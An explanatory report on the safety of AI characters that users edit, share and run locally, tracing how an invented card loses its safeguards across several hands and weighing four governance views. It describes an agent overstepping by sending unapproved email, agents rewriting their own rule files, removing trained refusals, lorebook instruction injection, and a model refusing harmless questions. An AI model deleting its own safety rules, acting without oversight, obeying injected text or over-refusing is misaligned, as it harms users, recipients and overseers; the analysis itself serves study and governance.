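# Safety of AI Characters That Users Can Modify, Share and Run on Their Own Hardware

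## Character files, local models and the layers where safeguards sit

An AI character is a persona that a language model plays in conversation, such as a detective, a tutor, a companion or a figure from a novel. Companies such as Character.AI run characters as a service, on their own computers and under their own rules. Many hobbyists instead write characters as plain text files, trade them on sharing sites, and run them with software on their own machines, often with a model they have also downloaded. Some have recently given their characters tools for sending email or running commands.

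Anyone who has a character file can edit it and share the new version. That is much of the pleasure of the hobby and also the source of its safety problem. A safeguard is anything that prevents, detects or limits harm, whether it sits in the model, the software, the sharing site or the law. A company that hosts a character holds all the technical parts and can keep its safeguards in place. When users hold the parts, a safeguard built into one of them lasts only until someone removes it, which people do for many reasons, some of them innocent.

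### What a card contains and how it reaches the model

A character definition is the text that sets out who the model should be (name, personality, background, sample dialogue, instructions). A character card is that text packaged as a file for sharing, often inside an image. In 404 Media's *DIY Chatbots Unleash Large Language Models’ Repressed Sexuality*, the reporter saved a card as an ordinary picture of a cartoon train. The character's text was in the picture's metadata, the hidden fields where a camera would record the date and place. The card came from Chub AI, which is a hub (a site or registry where people download cards, models or add-ons). Hugging Face and Ollama are well-known hubs for models.

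To chat, the reporter opened the picture in SillyTavern, a front end, or program where a user loads a card and types messages. Its developers describe it as "only an interface". It contains no model, so the user must connect it to one, either on the same machine or on a company's servers. SillyTavern is free and open-source, and it began in 2023 as a modified copy of an earlier program.

Cards follow a shared format, now in its third version. The original had six fields: name, description, personality, scenario, first message and example messages (Chatbot Manager, *V2 AI Character Cards, Additions to V1*, 2025). Version 2 added fields for alternative greetings, notes that only people read, and instructions that come after the conversation. Old cards are still usable. For example, a software library by the developer motioneffector reads cards in all three versions and converts them to the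 newest.

The table fills in the main fields for an invented character, a village herbalist named Wren, whose author is called Ana.

| Field | What Ana writes | When the text reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A herbalist of sixty, dry and patient, who has never left her valley | With every request |
| Personality, scenario | "Blunt, kind"; a traveller shelters in her shop from the rain | With every request |
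| First message (the greeting) | Wren looks up from her mortar and complains about the draught | Once, at the start |
| Example messages | Two short exchanges that show how she talks | Until the conversation needs the room |
| Main prompt (system prompt) | "Write Wren's next reply. Keep the story suitable for all ages." | With every request, usually first |
| Post-history instructions | "If the user describes a real illness, leave the story and suggest a doctor." | With every request, usually last, if the user's settings allow it |
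| Lorebook | A paragraph on marsh spirits, under the keyword "marsh" | When the keyword comes up |
| Creator's notes | "Please keep the line about doctors." | Usually never |

Each time the user sends a message, the front end combines these pieces with the conversation so far and the new message into a single text, the prompt, which it sends to the model. SillyTavern's *Prompts* gives a default opening line, which for Wren and a user named Tomas becomes "Write Wren's next reply in a fictional chat between Wren and Tomas." According to SillyTavern's *Characters*, a card's own main prompt, if it has one, replaces this default. The model receives nothing else. Ana's rule about doctors and her remark about dry humour are both sentences in the same prompt, distinguished only by their wording and position.

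Instructions at the end of the model's input usually carry more weight than the main prompt and can override it. The model also follows the style of the existing conversation, so a new rule in the main prompt has little effect on a chat that is already long. SillyTavern's developers suggest that users edit the chat history to remove unwanted replies, so users of this software can change the character's past replies as well as its instructions.

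Ana's safeguards can drop out of the prompt even when no one is attacking them. The front end sends a card's own closing instructions only if the user has turned on that setting. SillyTavern's *Character Design* explains that the front end drops example messages once the chat history fills the available space. A caution that Ana conveyed only by example would therefore fade in a long conversation. Users can also switch off, but not delete, any standard part of the prompt in the front end's *Prompt Manager*.

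SillyTavern's *World Info* (the program's own term for lorebooks) describes entries that pair keywords with a text. When a keyword appears in the chat, the front end inserts the text into the prompt. Authors mostly use this for background, but an entry can hold anything, including instructions. It can also be set to start only after the chat reaches a certain number of messages, or to trigger at random one time in a hundred. A person who reads Wren's description and tries her out for ten messages will not see an entry set to start at the fiftieth. A character can have several lorebooks, but only the main one is exported with the card. SillyTavern can display the finished prompt that went to the model, which gives users one good way to check what was inserted.

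### Models that people can download and change

Different models can reply differently to the same prompt. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Fine-tuning trains a model further on new examples to shift its weights toward a new style or task. An adapter stores the result of fine-tuning in a small separate file, which users load on top of the unchanged original model. A merge combines the weights of two or more related models, for example by averaging them, without further training. A derivative model is one made by altering or combining open-weight models.

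A quantized copy of a model stores each weight with fewer bits, so it fits on consumer hardware but loses some accuracy. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 13.5 at 4 bits. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* pairs a 2026 model of that size, Qwen3.6 27B, with graphics cards that have at least 24 gigabytes of memory, and a 4-billion-weight model with cards that have 6 to 8 gigabytes. SillyTavern's hardware advice also starts at about 6 to 8 gigabytes.

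Developers train most chat models to decline certain requests. These trained refusals are a safeguard stored in the model's weights, so they stay in the file when it is copied, unlike a filter on a company's server. But people can alter them, like everything else in the file. A safety-removed model is a derivative whose refusals someone has deliberately removed; its makers usually call it "uncensored". Many users get such a model from a redistributor, someone who repackages and republishes models that others have altered, typically as quantized copies. Several strangers may therefore have altered or repackaged a model before it reaches the user.

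### From talk to action

An agent runtime is software that lets a model run commands, browse, send messages and work on a schedule. OpenClaw is an open-source runtime that people install on their own machines. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes five parts, which work together when, for example, the owner sends a WhatsApp message asking to move a dentist's appointment. A gateway receives the message and routes it to the right conversation. The runtime builds a prompt from the character's files, the stored history and a list of available tools and add-ons. The model writes a request to use the calendar. The tool layer carries out that request and returns the result to the model for its next step. The model still produces only text, as it does in SillyTavern, but here software acts on that text. Jin and colleagues point out that the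 stored history also lets an error or a planted instruction affect later conversations.

Such an agent's character is defined in its soul file, SOUL.md. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends using the file for tone, opinions and boundaries, and the runtime puts it into the prompt of every normal session. The default version, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, includes rules such as "Don't leak private things into shared or public spaces." A few lines away, it also invites the agent to update the file as it learns, so the agent may rewrite those rules. The template asks the agent to tell the user when it changes the file.

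The guide includes a ready-made prompt asking the agent to rewrite its own soul file and delete "every rule that sounds corporate", which would describe many safety rules. OpenClaw's developers advise owners to keep operating rules in a separate file. This helps more with tidiness than with protection because, as Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* notes, the agent can read and edit all of these files.

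Skills are shareable add-ons for a runtime, made of written instructions and sometimes code. Their names and descriptions go into the prompt at the start. According to Anthropic, whose Claude models use the same kind of file, the model then loads a skill's full text when the skill looks relevant to the task. Owners can install skills from ClawHub, a public registry that scans them, but OpenClaw's *Skills* still advises treating other people's skills as "untrusted code". Front ends and runtimes also overlap. SillyTavern, a front end, has an option that lets a model trigger functions in its extensions.

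Soul files move between programs much as cards do. After a security scan, Hermes, a runtime from Nous Research, puts the soul file first in the prompt, in place of the built-in identity. Its import tool brings over an OpenClaw agent's soul file, memories and skills, along with the owner's command approvals, so a permission granted in OpenClaw can take effect in Hermes. A community packaging format from ClawSouls has fields for the author, version, licence and compatible models.

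### The safeguards of a hosted service, and what remains without one

A hosted service can place seven safeguards between a person and a harmful exchange. An age check applies at sign-up, and rules for creators limit which characters people may publish. When a user writes a message, an input filter screens it before it reaches the model. The model is trained to refuse some requests, and an output filter screens its replies. Logs let staff review conversations later, and account bans shut out people who keep breaking the rules.

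Few services run all seven well. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) studied Character.AI, which had over 20 million active users and let them build characters from fields much like those of a character card. They confirmed that a keyword filter screened what creators typed. They also reported a public character described as a "pedophile", which was still online several months later. The company did not announce until late October 2025 that it intended to ban users under 18.

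The table compares a service of this kind with the two setups that hobbyists use.

| Safeguard | Hosted platform | Own front end, hosted model | Everything local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age check | At sign-up, if the platform has one | Only what the model's provider asks of account holders | None |
| Rules for creators | The platform can reject or delete a character | The hub can remove a card, but not copies already downloaded | The same, and nothing at all for a card that never passed through a hub |
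| Input filter | Platform's, provider's or both | Provider's, if it has one | None, unless the user installs one |
| Trained refusals | Yes | Yes, but the user writes the whole prompt | Yes in an original model; weakened or gone in some derivatives |
| Output filter | Platform's, provider's or both | Provider's, if it has one | None, unless the user installs one |
| Logging | On the platform's servers | On the provider's servers and the user's machine | On the user's machine only |
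| Account ban | Yes | The provider can cut off access | There is no account to ban |

The middle column covers a wide range of strictness. At the strict end, 404 Media reported that OpenAI and Anthropic banned users for repeated violations, so those users lost the API keys (the codes that let a program reach a hosted model) on which their characters ran. OpenAI also enforced its rules by sending a cease-and-desist letter to Janitor.ai, a character site. The site's administrators then had to host their own model, which put the whole site out of OpenAI's reach. At the loose end, SillyTavern's list of supported services includes Mancer, which it describes as not censoring responses. With such a provider, the middle column looks much like the right-hand one, apart from the log and the account.

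The refusals row also does not show a difference between ChatGPT and the API. In ChatGPT, OpenAI's instructions come first and the user cannot change them. 404 Media found that hobbyists went to the API because it gave them the same models without those instructions.

OpenClaw's *Local models* states that "Local models do not provide hosted providers' safety filters." It adds that small or heavily quantized copies raise the risk of prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains text that the model follows as if the owner had written it. The hardware it suggests for running a local agent comfortably costs around $30,000. Most hobbyists will have much cheaper hardware, so the typical local agent runs on a small or heavily quantized model.

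### Wren changes hands

Ana posts Wren's card on a hub, whose moderators can refuse it or take it down later. Tomas downloads the card and opens it in his own front end, with a paid connection to a hosted model. Because he isn't using a character platform, no platform's age check, filters or records apply. The model's provider still has its own versions of these safeguards and could notice trouble. Ana has no way to notice it, because the card works without any contact with her.

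Tomas finds that Wren breaks off the story whenever a villager catches a cold, so he deletes the instruction about doctors and posts his version. That instruction was the only line in the card that dealt with real illness. Anyone who compared the two files would see the change at once, but the only clue in his version is Ana's note asking people to keep a line that is no longer there.

Ruth downloads Tomas's version. She writes for adults, so she drops the sentence about all ages, and for her own amusement she gives Wren the name and favourite sayings of her school botany teacher. The card now depicts a real person without her consent. The hub's moderators have no way to recognise the teacher, though her former pupils might, and she will find out only if one of them tells her.

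Joel likes Ruth's version and wants to run it without a subscription. He picks a quantized copy of a merged model because it fits his graphics card and writes good prose. Its maker has labelled it "uncensored", which Joel barely registers. Running this model locally removes the provider's filters, log and power to ban him, along with most of the model's trained refusals. Only Joel is in a position to notice this, by reading the model's page or testing it.

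Finally, Joel pastes the text into a soul file, connects the agent to his email and gives it a skill for ordering garden supplies. Until now, a bad reply only appeared on a screen. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the owner's machine without asking for approval. Its developers call this a deliberate convenience for a single trusted owner, who can tighten the setting, but Joel leaves it unchanged. When his aunt writes that she has had a cough for a month, Wren answers from Joel's address, in character, with a recipe for marsh-root tea. Joel could find the message in his sent mail, or his aunt could notice that he sounds odd.

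No one in this chain meant harm, and each change was reasonable for the person who made it. Ana's line about doctors would have applied to the aunt's cough, but it had been lost three copies earlier.

### Who may be harmed, and what the user wants

A character can harm three groups of people. The first is users, who may take bad advice, grow dependent, or lose files to a faulty agent. The second is other people, such as the aunt, who receive what the character writes or suffer from what it does. The third is people depicted, such as the teacher or anyone else whose name, face or manner goes into a card without consent. The safeguards do not cover these groups equally. An age check protects young users but does very little for anyone else. Rules for creators are the main technical protection for people depicted, because a filter that screens for dangerous instructions is not designed to stop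 a polite imitation of a real woman. The second group depends mostly on refusals, filters, and records that let someone trace the harm afterwards.

The difference among users that matters most for safety is whether they want a safeguard or want it removed. Kieserman and colleagues found both kinds of user on Character.AI. Some complained that characters pushed scenes toward sex or violence unprompted, and many complained that there was too little of it. People can have innocent reasons for wanting a safeguard removed. Several hobbyists told 404 Media that part of the appeal was a safe place to express themselves, especially on a local setup cut off from any app that might collect their data. One botmaker said that people sometimes use characters to explore desires they would be too nervous or embarrassed to try in real life. Kieserman and colleagues also collected 830 posts about self-described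 addiction to chats with characters, and the same person may want a limit in the morning and remove it at night.

A safeguard that anyone can delete still protects a user who wants it, just as a seat belt protects a driver who could unbuckle it. Joel would probably have kept the line about doctors if he had known about it, but he had no way to see that it was gone. A user who doesn't want the safeguard can delete the same line in a few seconds, and only something outside that user's control can make a difference: a provider, a hub, a court, or refusals that are hard to strip from the weights. Other people and people depicted are exposed to both kinds of user and can't choose which kind they meet.

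## Four views on where control should lie

Wren passed through four people's hands before she wrote to Joel's aunt. Four views on where control should lie have serious defenders, and each suggests a different response to this case. Under control before release, the company that trained the original model could have trained it differently or kept it back. Under control of distribution, the hub could have refused to carry an "uncensored" copy. Under user control, Joel would have been free to run what he liked on his own computer, then held to account for the email. Under community self-government, the hobbyists who trade cards could have made it bad manners to delete a safety line without saying so.

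Most of these defenders write about open-weight models in general, often with weapons or hacking in mind, so their arguments need some adjusting before they apply to a character such as a village herbalist.

### Control before release

The fullest statement comes from Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, whose authors work at universities, at the UK's AI Security Institute and at Hugging Face itself. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

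1. A user who has the model's file can switch off any safeguard that runs alongside it, such as a filter on its replies.
2. With enough further training, a user can also undo any safeguard in the weights.
3. Nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded, or watch what happens to them.
4. So the decisions that still count after release are those the developer made before it: what the model learned, and whether, when and to whom to hand it over.

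Few people dispute the first premise, and Joel's setup had no filter to begin with. On the second, Casper and colleagues write that "safeguards for any model can be undone", so a designer can at most make undoing them tedious. For the third, they compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. It gave up the option to do the same with another model, gpt-oss-120b, by publishing the weights.

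The remaining places for control are the training data and the release decision. If a developer removes texts on dangerous pathogens before training, the model never learns the subject, so a later user has no hidden knowledge to uncover. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that "a capability that was never learned cannot be reactivated by a downstream user". This is slightly too reassuring, because the user can still teach the model the missing subject. But that takes more work than reactivating knowledge the model already has, and Casper and colleagues read the evidence as favouring filtering over safeguards added afterwards, at least when developers filter out whole fields of science.

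Tse and colleagues propose that a developer publish weights without restriction only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, both for the model as released and for the uncensored versions that others will make from it. To assess that risk, the developer first attacks its own model, strips out the safeguards and measures what the stripped version can do. If the risk is tolerable only with extra precautions, the developer should release in stages or to vetted users. It should suspend the release if the model crosses a red line.

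Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, explain that testing only the original model is not enough, because an evaluation covers one particular model. Other people then fine-tune it, merge it, compress it and connect it to tools, and no one has to repeat the evaluation at any of those steps. They propose that public bodies sort AI systems into three tiers, with open weights in the lowest and no public download in the highest. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiers, based on demonstrated safety and the risk in context.

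Wren would be an awkward case for such a scheme. Toh and Jain rate a system on capability, autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its purpose and safety record, and its highest tier on any of these becomes its overall tier. As a talking character on a small model, Wren belongs near the bottom. But Joel's version answers email without asking him. This comes close to "delegated authority over external actions", the second-highest of their five autonomy levels, which pushes a system toward the top tier. No company offered this version to anyone. Joel put her together from a model, a runtime and a text file, and a regulator could have approved each of them without seeing the combination.

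The argument has a larger weakness for characters. According to *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), filtering may be better at preventing complex harms, such as help with weapons, than simple ones, such as offensive text. Casper and colleagues report the same pattern for toxicity. Most of the harm a companion can do is of the simple kind. A model needs no rare knowledge to flatter a lonely person, press for sex or imitate a botany teacher, and a developer who wanted to filter out every example of manipulation would have to remove most novels. Filtering also does nothing about text added to the prompt later, including text from lorebooks. Casper and colleagues describe a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats but could still answer questions about them when researchers put a textbook or paper in its prompt.

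Decisions about future releases also don't affect the models already on people's hard drives, and older models can still write convincing companions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly objects that closing access alone moves the problem to "less visible and less governable spaces". The paper compares weights to encryption, which spreads as files that can be copied instantly, and proposes putting controls on computer chips instead.

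Defenders of early control can accept much of this. Toh and Jain say that for low-capability systems the benefits of openness outweigh the loss of control. In its strongest form, then, the argument for early control applies to the most capable models and the agents people build on them, and much less to a talking character on a home computer.

### Control of distribution

Joel downloaded a model after someone else had removed its refusals. The case for controlling distribution begins with people like him, who use modified models but don't modify them themselves.

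Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four groups. Ordinary users run the models they find without changing the weights. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine, professional teams can rebuild much more of it, and a few well-resourced actors can match the original developer. They think what passes between these groups matters more than any one group. Once a capable team strips a model's safeguards and publishes the result, ordinary users need no skill to use it. A small number of people therefore remove safeguards for a large number of users, who download the modified models mostly from a few well-known sites.

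A hub can affect many users with one decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face as "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users", though it adds that motivated people can still find copies elsewhere. Tse and colleagues say that hosting platforms are "where oversight actually happens". They say the main means of control left after release are identity checks and monitoring by platforms and by the businesses that deploy models.

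The argument depends on the claim that a little inconvenience puts off a lot of people. Paul Bleakley, a criminal justice professor who studies online sexual abuse of minors, relies on it too. In *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions*, Weiss and Sternlicht (2024) quote his worry that chatbots which play children in sexual scenarios are "lowering the bar of access". If ease of access draws people in, making access harder should keep some of them out.

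Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) generally favour open release in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, but they still support a version of this. In the case of sexual images made of real people without consent, they argue that stopping the spread of the general image models behind them is not feasible, because those models can run on a phone or a laptop. They consider a crackdown on distributing models specially adapted to make such images both feasible and warranted. They also mention Stop NCII, a nonprofit that coordinates the removal of known images across platforms. Targeting the adapted models suits hubs well, since a moderator can often recognise a model built for abuse from its description, whereas a general model has thousands of uses.

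Despite its doubts about closing access, *The Open-Weight Paradox* would make commercial distributors legally responsible for foreseeable harm, in proportion to their part in it. The same reasoning extends to payment firms, since a site that sells subscriptions needs a company to process its payments, and that company can refuse. Chub AI, for example, began charging for its own chat service in 2023, from $5 a month, and its founder told Weiss and Sternlicht that the site was bringing in more than $1 million a year. A payment firm's refusal would not affect a hobbyist who gives cards away.

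People can get around control of distribution in several ways. Tse and colleagues concede that when people alter a model and upload it again, the original's restrictions on use often do not carry over. Casper and colleagues note that large hubs struggle to identify the models that break their rules. Pressure in one place can also push people somewhere less governed, as when OpenAI's legal letter led Janitor.ai to host its own model. The argument for controlling distribution also fits models better than characters. A model takes up many gigabytes and somebody has to pay to host it, while a character card is a picture that one person can send to another in a chat message. Control of distribution could have kept Joel from his "uncensored" merge, but it would have been less likely to stop Ruth's imitation of her teacher from reaching a circle of former pupils.

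### User control

Eric Hartford, in *Uncensored Models*, a blunt essay from 2023, defends the safety-removed models that he makes and publishes. He gives four reasons.

Hartford's first reason is cultural. Many open chat models of the time were trained on ChatGPT's answers and so picked up OpenAI's judgments about what to refuse, which he saw as broadly American and politically liberal. He wants Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each to have a model of their own, and says there is no "one true correct alignment" (alignment here means the values and limits that training gives a model). His second reason is that refusals block legitimate uses. A novelist may need a murderer to behave like one, erotic roleplay is legal, and wanting to know how a bomb works is different from building one. His third reason is ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He thinks a model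 should no more argue with its owner than a toaster does. His last reason, which he calls composability, is that people who want to add their own limits to a model need to start with one that doesn't already have somebody else's.

Of these reasons, the point about novels is the hardest to answer for characters, because fiction needs villains and a model that refuses to write them is a poor writing tool. The cultural argument supports having many kinds of limits, but not removing them all. Composability would produce that variety if people who download an unrestricted model added their own limits, but Hartford gives no evidence that they do.

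Ownership is a good argument when the machine affects only its owner. It is weaker when the machine affects someone else, and a model, unlike a toaster, can write to other people. Hartford partly allows for this. He thinks refusals are "unarguably a good thing" in popular public chatbots, and he tells his readers that they are responsible for what they do with a model's output, as they would be with a knife or a car. In the strongest version of his position, therefore, Joel may run whatever he likes but is liable for what he does with the output, including the tea recipe.

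Local use also offers privacy and stability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists control over sensitive data among the benefits of open weights, since a person who runs a model at home need not send anything to a company. Few people have more sensitive data than someone who confides in a companion every night. A local copy stays as it is, and a model that nobody can recall can't be taken away from a user who has grown attached to it. Casper and colleagues count the GPT-4o reversal in favour of hosting, but it will look different to a user whose companion ran on the withdrawn version, because the character's manner changed and the user had no say in it.

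Kapoor and colleagues focus on who decides what behaviour is acceptable. The developer of a closed model decides this alone for everyone who uses it. When the weights are open, other people can set different limits.

#### The marginal-risk argument

The more careful part of the case for user control concerns the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, the harm they add to what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search, rather than by the total harm people do with them. An open model that repeats what Wikipedia says about a germ adds very little marginal risk. They set out six steps for estimating this risk and work through two cases. The table gives their answers, as of early 2024, for sexual images of real people made without consent.

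| Step | What the analyst has to establish | Their answer for sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of people they know, or of public figures |
| Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models | A good deal: people have long used Photoshop, and one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images with earlier techniques |
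| Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Platforms can take images down, and some open-source communities discourage the practice |
| Marginal risk | What open models add | Considerable: people can adapt a model to depict a specific person, and then non-experts can use it |
| Ease of defence | Whether new defences can keep up | Hard for general models, feasible for specially adapted ones |
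| Uncertainty | What the analysis assumes | Existing models will stay in use, and abuse may move to small or encrypted platforms |

In the other case, the search for security holes in software, they found the marginal risk low because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. That finding is now dated, since by September 2026 *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) was reporting on the aftermath of a string of major hacks by AI systems. Kapoor and colleagues had expected the risk to change as models improved, so the hacks are more a reason to repeat the assessment than to reject the method.

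They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that those studies had not shown on their own that open models add to the danger, though not that the studies were wrong. The argument appeals to people who dislike restrictions because anyone who wants a restriction must show that added danger, and most had not done so.

The paper lists several limits of its framework. The framework does not weigh benefits against risks, and it cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. It may show that developers and platforms need to coordinate, but it does not make them do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that if each release is accepted because it is only slightly riskier than the last, a long run of releases can add up to a large increase in risk. Wren changed in the same way, through edits that were each small compared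 with the version before.

A more basic difficulty with characters is that Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk in terms of intentional misuse. Joel hadn't misused anything, and neither has a user who slides into dependence on a companion. Anyone who applies the framework to characters has to add accidental harm and harm to the user, and choose what to compare the character with. A companion that talks back every evening may look like something new compared with a novel, but a private one may add much less risk compared with a hosted character service whose filters miss a great deal.

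#### How sellers and site owners argue it

The founder of Chub AI, who goes by Lore, makes a rougher version of the same argument. Lore told Weiss and Sternlicht that the site was like Archive of Our Own, a long-running collection of fan fiction, whose operators had faced the same disputes "for decades". On this view, a card is fiction, a private chat is a way of reading it, and neither involves a real person. Lore applied the argument even to sexual roleplay with child characters, which the reporters found among the site's most popular scenarios. He said it was "just unilaterally good" if people who want such material can have it "without a real child being involved".

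The last claim, that the fiction replaces abuse instead of leading to it, is empirical, and the experts in the article disagree about it. Jacob Appel, who directs ethics education in psychiatry at Mount Sinai, thought such chatbots might help protect real children but said it was too early for firm conclusions. Bleakley thought they could lead to abuse. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, one of Kapoor's co-authors, objected more to the business than to the fiction, because a company can tune a chatbot to be sexy and also "to be addictive". No one can do that to a story on Archive of Our Own. His objection applies less to a character that runs on the user's own machine, because no company profits from longer conversations there.

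User control now has commercial backers as well. Wright describes Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup whose slogan is AI that "doesn't say no". It sells access to models with the refusals removed, and advertises them for security testing and other work "other models refuse to do". There is some demand for such models. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, many customers complained that it turned down harmless questions about biology and computer security, the same complaint Hartford had made three years earlier. A spokesperson for Abliteration said its models still won't write text that describes child sexual abuse material or self-harm.

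Defenders of this view say little about its premise that the user is an adult. A model on a home computer cannot identify who is typing, so someone who accepts every argument above for adults still has to say what should happen when a fourteen-year-old uses the same machine.

### Community self-government

Defenders of self-government think character makers can keep order among themselves, as modders (people who alter video games and share the results) and open-source programmers do. Both groups have shared editable files for decades, and no company supervises most of these exchanges. The participants maintain what order there is by crediting one another, warning about bad files, recording changes and shutting out people who cheat.

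They argue that a reader who liked Ana's card would notice what Tomas had cut, whereas an automated filter would accept his version as just another valid card. Many authors also want downloads and a good reputation, and a community can withhold both. Its customs apply even in places that no hub controls, because members keep them wherever they go. Finally, people like Joel, who lost a safeguard by accident, need only a note saying what someone has removed, not policing.

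Licences can turn such customs into written terms. BigCode, a project that built an open model for writing computer code, released it under a licence that restricts its use. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) explains that anyone who shares the model or a changed version must pass on the same restrictions or similar ones. They must also keep the model card, the page that documents a model, and supply one of equal or better quality for the changed version. Other projects may reuse the licence text. Under terms like these, Tomas would have had to keep Ana's rule or something close to it, and describe what he had done. The licence field in ClawSouls' packages for soul files would at least provide a place for such terms.

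Some people who worry about frontier models accept self-governance for less capable ones. Tse and colleagues recommend only light measures, including self-governance by communities and industry, for models well below the frontier. Most of the models hobbyists run are in this group. They also cite scholars who argue that openness improves safety because more people look for flaws and fix them sooner, but they add that this depends on whether a community has the skill and coordination to act on what it finds.

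The legal basis for restricting how people use a model is weaker than BigCode's terms suggest. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examines Apache 2.0, one of the most common open-source licences for models. Apache grants broad rights without conditions on use and lists everything a person must do to redistribute the work. A developer who prohibits harassment on a separate page is contradicting the licence, and the licence often takes precedence. Licences with built-in restrictions avoid that conflict, but courts have hardly tested them. An expert interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) warned that they can create a "false sense of security", since developers may assume that users are obeying terms nobody enforces.

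A community also enforces its own values, and these may be the problem. When Weiss and Sternlicht asked Lore about running a site whose members seemed to relish sexual roleplay with child characters, he answered, "Disappointed, but unsurprised." He said he moderated the pictures heavily and left the text prompts alone. If the members of a site approve of a character, its author doesn't need to take it down to stay in good standing with them. The people depicted have the most to fear from this. The botany teacher, for example, has no standing on a card site and probably doesn't know that it exists. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that efforts inside open-source communities can stop people from making sexual images of others without consent, because someone whom one group turns away can get the software elsewhere.

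### Which views can be held together

In August 2026 Z.AI released a model called GLM-5.3 in the careful way that supporters of early control recommend. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, the company first let vetted security partners try the model, then broadened access, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. On August 31 Abliteration launched a version with the refusals removed.

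A supporter of early control would say that staging gave time for testing, but that someone was always going to remove the refusals, so only the training data and the decision to publish could have made a lasting difference. Someone who favours control of distribution would point out that Abliteration is much easier to reach than an anonymous uploader because it has a name, a website and customers. A defender of user control would say that security testers got a tool they needed for lawful work. A believer in self-government might take some comfort in the two limits that Abliteration set voluntarily, though nobody outside the company can enforce them.

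Most of these positions can be combined. Tse and colleagues support control both before release and over distribution, with the developer limiting what it releases and hubs dealing with what others make of it. Kapoor and colleagues combine a presumption in favour of open models with a crackdown on those adapted for abuse. Hartford's wish for limits that people add themselves would fit well with a community that wrote and shared good ones. Hartford could also agree with Toh and Jain to let Joel use a small model that only talks without interference, though they disagree about nearly everything else.

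The remaining conflicts are narrower. Early control and user control cannot both prevail in deciding whether to release a highly capable model, because withholding it denies it to everyone and publishing it is irreversible. Control of distribution and user control conflict over hubs, since a right to run a model is little use to a person who cannot find it. Self-government and every form of outside control conflict over who sets the rules when members and outsiders disagree about what is acceptable.

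Values account for part of this. A person who thinks adults should be free to harm themselves will not change their mind because of a download count. But each position also relies on claims that evidence could support or undermine, and the main ones are these:

1. **Does safety training in a model's weights survive modification?** Early control assumes that it mostly doesn't. If refusals lasted through the merging and compressing that hobbyists do, there would be less reason to withhold models.
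2. **How far does a written character change what a model does?** If a card alone can make a well-trained model behave badly, control over models misses much of the problem. If the model matters more, a lost line in a card matters less.
3. **Do people stop getting a model when a hub takes it down?** Control of distribution needs the answer to be yes for most of them. If copies reappear under new names within days and are as easy to find, takedowns achieve little.
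4. **What do character-sharing sites host, and what do they remove?** A hub may have the power to act and not use it, or may enforce its rules on pictures and ignore the text.
5. **Do privately run characters cause harm that other fiction and hosted services do not?** The marginal-risk argument depends on this. So does Lore's claim that fictional abuse takes the place of the real kind.
6. **Have communities kept to their norms when some members wanted to break them?** Game modding and open-source deepfake software offer longer records than character cards do, with cases in which the victims were outsiders.
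7. **Do scanning, signing and permissions protect people who install shared agents?** A signature shows who published a file and whether anyone has altered it since. Such tools could help a user like Joel, who wants protection, without restricting anyone who doesn't, but only if they catch the dangerous files and people leave them switched on.
8. **Who is legally responsible for a character that several people have changed?** Hartford's bargain of freedom in exchange for liability requires a court that can find the liable person. With Wren, that could mean Joel, Ruth, Tomas, the maker of the merged model, the hub, or nobody.

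## Whether safety training in a model's weights survives modification

Joel's merged model had lost most of its refusals before he downloaded it. Supporters of early control expect this to happen to almost any open-weight model, and tests so far support that expectation. But people also remove refusals by accident, which calls for different remedies than deliberate removal does. And one defence, applied to the training data, has lasted much longer than refusals do.

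### A thin layer over knowledge the model keeps

A chat model gets nearly all of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict a huge amount of text, including any about poisons, fraud and explosives. A much shorter stage then trains it to hold a conversation and to decline certain requests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, describes the view that this later training is a "wrapper" around the model's abilities and leaves them in place.

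A model that refuses to explain how to forge a prescription usually still contains the explanation. Someone who wants it only has to remove the refusal behavior, which is cheap. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) mentions a team that removed most of the protections from a model with 70 billion weights for less than $200, with 2024 technology. Such changes don't necessarily make a model noticeably worse at other tasks.

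The habit is often shallow in another sense too. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Refusal Patterns* that ordinary safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply, the "I cannot" that leads into the rest of a refusal. They gave this training to Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, and it then answered about 3% of harmful requests unsafely. When they bypassed the opening words, it answered about 43% unsafely.

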